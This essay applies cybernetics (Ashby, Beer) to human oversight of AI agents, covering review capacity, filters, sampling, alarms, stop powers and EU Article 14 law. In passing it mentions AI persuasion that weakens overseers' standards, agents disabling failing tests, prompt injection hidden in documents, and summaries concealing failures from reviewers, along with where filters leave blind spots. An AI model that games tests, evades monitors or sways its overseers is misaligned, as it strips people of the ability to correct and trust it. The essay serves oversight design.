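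Overseers should record their confidence along with their verdicts. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI could make people less sure of their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. An overseer who has become less sure might still reject a risky release, but give way the next time someone asks.

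None of these measures can show whether a new standard is better than the old one. To judge that, someone has to examine the reasons for the change, preferably someone the AI hasn't already persuaded. If the owner now wants six days of testing because of the fault records, a colleague who has never discussed the schedule with the AI can read the same records and check whether they support the change.

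## How should an organisation spend limited human oversight?

Checking whether an AI has changed an overseer's standards takes time that the overseer could have spent checking the AI. Ashby held that a regulator with fixed capacity has to choose what to regulate (13/2). He compared this with Ronald Fisher's work in statistics. Fisher showed that there is a maximum amount of information that even the cleverest statistician can get from a given set of data, so the statistician's job is to get close to that maximum. Similarly, an organisation has to get as much as it can from its reviewers' limited time.

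### A hundred decisions for 6,000 actions

Suppose a company's AI agents take 6,000 actions a day, of which 60 are harmful. One reviewer can judge 100 actions a day and recognises every harmful action they check. If the reviewer picks actions at random, they find one harmful action a day on average and miss the other 59.

A filter can do much better. Suppose software flags any action that deletes files or sends data outside the company, and this catches 36 of the harmful actions along with 39 harmless ones. The reviewer can read all 75 and still review 25 others. But if the software flagged 300 actions, including the same 36 harmful ones, the reviewer could read only a third of them and would find about 12 of the harmful ones.

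Grouping can work even better, or no better than checking at random. Suppose the actions fall into 100 groups of 60 similar ones, and the reviewer checks one from each group. If every group is either all harmful or all harmless, the 60 harmful actions form a single group, and the reviewer can reject them all after one check. That uniformity within groups is a constraint in Ashby's sense. If 60 groups each contain one harmful action, the check in each of those groups has a one-in-60 chance of finding it.

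| How the reviewer spends the day | Harmful actions found | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions at random | 1 | 59 |
| All 75 flagged actions, plus 25 others at random | 36 | 24 |
| 100 of the 300 actions flagged by a worse filter | 12 | 48 |
| One action per group, if groups are uniform | 60 | 0 |
| One action per group, if the harm is scattered | 1 | 59 |

The table counts all harmful actions equally, but a reviewer should also consider how much damage each could do. If an action has a 1% chance of losing £1,000, checking it saves £10 on average. An action with a 0.01% chance of losing £1 million is a hundred times less likely to go wrong, yet checking it saves £100 on average. Nobody knows such small probabilities accurately, so it may be safer to deny agents permission to take the most damaging actions.

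### Beer's tools

Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's law to companies, saw two ways to close the gap between managers and what they manage. Managers can *attenuate*, or reduce, the variety that reaches them, for example by filtering and grouping, and they can *amplify* the variety of their own responses. Changing the instructions that all the agents follow is amplification, because one decision alters thousands of actions. For example, a rule against emailing customer records could prevent a leak every day, while rejecting a single email that contains them prevents only one.

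Beer's *viable system model* divides an organisation into five parts. In a company that runs AI agents, they might look like this:

- System 1 does the work. It consists of teams of agents and the people who supervise them directly.
- System 2 stops the teams from getting in one another's way, for example by scheduling access to shared files.
- System 3 manages current operations, shares out resources and audits the teams.
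- System 4 looks outward and ahead, for example to what the next AI model will be able to do.
- System 5 sets policy and settles conflicts between running today's operations efficiently and preparing for change.

*Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) explains that each level deals only with the variety it is responsible for and can pass other problems on. The model repeats at every scale, so each team in System 1 has its own versions of all five parts. If ten team leaders face 100 questions each and settle 95 of them, 50 questions reach the head of department. If the head of department settles 45 of those, five reach the board.

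Each level may play down bad news before passing it on. Beer's remedy was the *algedonic channel*, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries urgent signals past the usual hierarchy. A signal goes out when a unit performs much worse or better than it normally can. If nobody corrects a problem within a set time, the signal goes to a higher level.

Such an alarm contains little information about the cause. Whoever receives it is like Ashby's railway signalman in a fog (12/2), who knows about the fog but has trouble finding out where the trains are. The recipient therefore needs the authority to immediately do something simple and safe, such as pausing the agents.

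### Responses at the right scale

*The CASE Framework* describes a hypothetical scenario in which reviewing actions one by one would fail. An agent in an IT department mistakes a harmless login for a stolen account and records the account as stolen in a store that other agents consult. Those agents then lock accounts and isolate devices across the company. Reviewers receive thousands of tickets, each plausible on its own. Extra reviewers could also miss the common cause if they judged one ticket at a time. Someone has to notice the abnormal number of lockouts and be able to stop them all.

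In *Special Operations Forces*, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam extend the law of requisite variety to problems like this. A regulator needs enough variety at each scale on which disturbances occur, but increasing variety at one scale reduces it at another. Ten reviewers who each approve or reject an action independently can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns of decisions. If all ten have to act together, they can produce only two, but their joint decision has ten times the reach.

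Norman and Bar-Yam compare this with the body, where muscles move in unison to catch a ball while immune cells act separately against bacteria, and neither could do the other's job. They argue that a hierarchy suits large-scale action because it filters out detail on the way up, but suits small-scale decisions badly because they need that detail.

A company could therefore give a central office the power to pause all its agents or change their shared instructions, and leave individual cases to the teams that understand them. The central office would watch totals, such as lockouts per hour, that no single team can see. Norman and Bar-Yam developed the theory for military forces and support it with analogies, so applying it to AI oversight is still a proposal.

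### Acting before the outcome is settled

Ashby's basic scheme assumes that the regulator finishes its work before the outcome starts to be settled (12/3). A mouse manages this when it reaches its hole before the cat catches it. The reviewer in the example is much slower, and the agents take 60 more actions while the reviewer considers one. If the reviewer takes half an hour to notice that a faulty instruction has started to cause harm, the agents will have taken 375 actions by then.

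Daily averages can hide this problem. The 75 flagged actions fit within a day's capacity of 100 decisions, but if they all arrive at nine in the morning, the last one waits six hours for a verdict.

Ashby's first remedy is to send information to the regulator faster. Nerve fibres evolved insulating sheaths that speed up their signals, and merchants used telegraph cables so that a port could prepare before a perishable cargo arrived. Faster alerts would also help an AI overseer, but the overseer would still need five minutes to judge an action.

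The company can also delay the point at which an action becomes permanent. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for a week, the reviewer has a week to object. Nobody can reliably recall an email, so the agent should wait for approval before it sends a sensitive one. *The CASE Framework* similarly recommends advance approval only for high-consequence actions and a way to reverse others afterwards. If an action can neither wait nor be undone, people have to decide in advance when the agent may take it. The company also has to decide what happens when the review queue is full. Automatically approving everything that has waited too long would remove oversight just when the agents were producing the most alarms.

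### Power that nobody uses

A company can have a stop button, a good filter and a fast alarm, and still fail to act. In Chin and colleagues' terms, its effective variety is then smaller than its intrinsic variety. One of their examples is a heating system that is powerful enough for the room but set so that it never runs at full strength. A reviewer with the authority to stop the agents is in a similar position if their manager punishes false alarms, or if they approve everything in the last hour of a shift.

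The rejection rate doesn't reveal this problem, because a reviewer who rejects one action in 100 may be careless or may have well-behaved agents. The company could find out by slipping some known harmful actions into the queue. If the reviewer caught only nine of 20, we should expect them to reject about 16 of the 36 harmful actions the filter sends them, and the table above would be much too optimistic.

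Chin and colleagues care about whether people achieve their goals, so they don't treat close supervision as valuable in itself. They cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control at a higher level requires giving some up at a lower one. A manager who insists on approving every change to a file may have no time left to ask whether the project is worth doing.

Chin and colleagues also argue that AI can widen the gap between the disturbances an organisation faces and people's ability to respond to them. It can add disturbances, as when people flood courts with fake evidence made by AI, and it can reduce people's ability to respond, as when their skills fade through lack of use. These examples illustrate a conceptual framework, and Chin and colleagues don't measure whether organisations that follow it keep more control.

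### Can a company calculate how much oversight it needs?

*The CASE Framework* tries to turn Beer's tools into a test that a company can pass or fail:

human variety × G ≥ agent variety

G is the *gain*, the factor by which tools such as automatic triage and summaries multiply the number of actions people can oversee. Under the framework, deployment would be blocked until the condition holds at the busiest moment. If all 6,000 actions in the example needed separate judgements, a reviewer who can make 100 decisions would need a gain of 60.

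Another risk in the framework is the "zero-touch deployment paradox". The easier agents are to deploy, the faster their number outgrows what people can oversee. Ten agents form 45 pairs in which one agent might interfere with the other, and 100 agents form 4,950. The framework's creators report that on platforms they ran, automating deployment made oversight the main limit on growth. This is only their own experience, but it is a good reason to budget for agents and oversight together.

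The inequality itself is less convincing. It repeats the popular mistake about Ashby's law by leaving out buffering, so it overstates the need whenever one response suits many actions. *The CASE Framework* also gives a version in bits, where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system's:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which cannot exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets this condition, even one who pays no attention.

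Three studies accompany the framework. The first classified 62 public reports of failures by AI agents and found that 82% involved more than one kind of safeguard and 69% involved human oversight. The second examined the documentation of 22 tools for running agents and found that eight fully covered human oversight, while none fully covered interactions between agents. The third rated 35 companies' deployments from public descriptions and placed all of them in the lowest of five bands.

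These results suggest that few companies can show good oversight of interacting agents. They don't show how many companies lack it, because the third study counted undisclosed safeguards as missing. In the first study, AI models did the initial classification and the lead author settled disagreements.

Two of the framework's predictions also failed. One was that many incidents would fall mainly under agent interactions or human oversight, but only 15% did. The other was that human oversight would be the weakest area in most deployments, but the monitoring of interactions was the weakest. None of the studies measured G or tested whether companies that satisfied the inequality had fewer failures, so the calculation remains a proposal.

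### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, including interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an AI produces. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that they should understand what the system can and can't do.

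A stop button gives overseers intrinsic variety, and Article 14's clause on automation bias is about whether they will use it. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may supervise. *The CASE Framework* suggests that auditors ask companies for their variety calculations. A record of how many alarms each reviewer handles at peak times would be useful evidence, but the law doesn't contain the framework's inequality.

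The requirement doesn't apply yet. *The CASE Framework*, dated August 2026, says that the requirement took effect that month, but the EU had postponed it in July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. An agent that only edits a company's own code may well fall outside these rules, so the company would have to set its own standard of oversight.

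### What a filter hides

Even with the good filter, the reviewer in the example misses 24 harmful actions a day. Suppose four are deletions or transfers that the software should have flagged, and the other 20 are of a kind nobody thought of, such as agents switching off tests that their code fails. If the reviewer reads only flagged actions, they never see these 20, so they have no reason to add a rule against them.

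The same blind spot can spread to the company's other safeguards. *The CASE Framework* proposes an *error budget*, under which agents lose freedom as their errors add up:

budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

With a target of 99% and 6,000 decisions, the error budget is 60. The agents make 60 errors, but the reviewer finds only 36, so they appear to have 24 left. Summaries can also hide failures from the reviewer. In another of the framework's hypothetical cases, hidden instructions in a document take over an agent, and the summary that reaches the reviewer conceals what happened.

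This is a serious objection to relying on filters alone, and the 25 spare decisions partly answer it. If the reviewer uses them to check random unflagged actions, and reads the original records instead of summaries, they will find a harmful action only about once in ten working days. Over 20 working days, they have an 82% chance of finding at least one action of the unknown kind. They can then add a rule to the filter, and if the rule catches nine in ten such actions, it will expose 18 harmful actions every day.

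Sampling works badly for rare faults. The reviewer would take 237 working days on average, or about a year, to find a fault that occurs once a day. If the reviewer checked 500 unflagged actions in a month and found nothing wrong, there could still be about 35 harmful ones a day, at 95% confidence. For a rare fault that could do great damage, the company needs a passive defence, such as keeping the agent off the internet.

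The company should set aside the time for sampling in advance, because flagged actions will nearly always seem more urgent. Even with the worse filter, 12% of flagged actions are harmful, compared with about 0.4% of the rest. A reviewer who always chose the action most likely to be harmful would never check an unflagged one.
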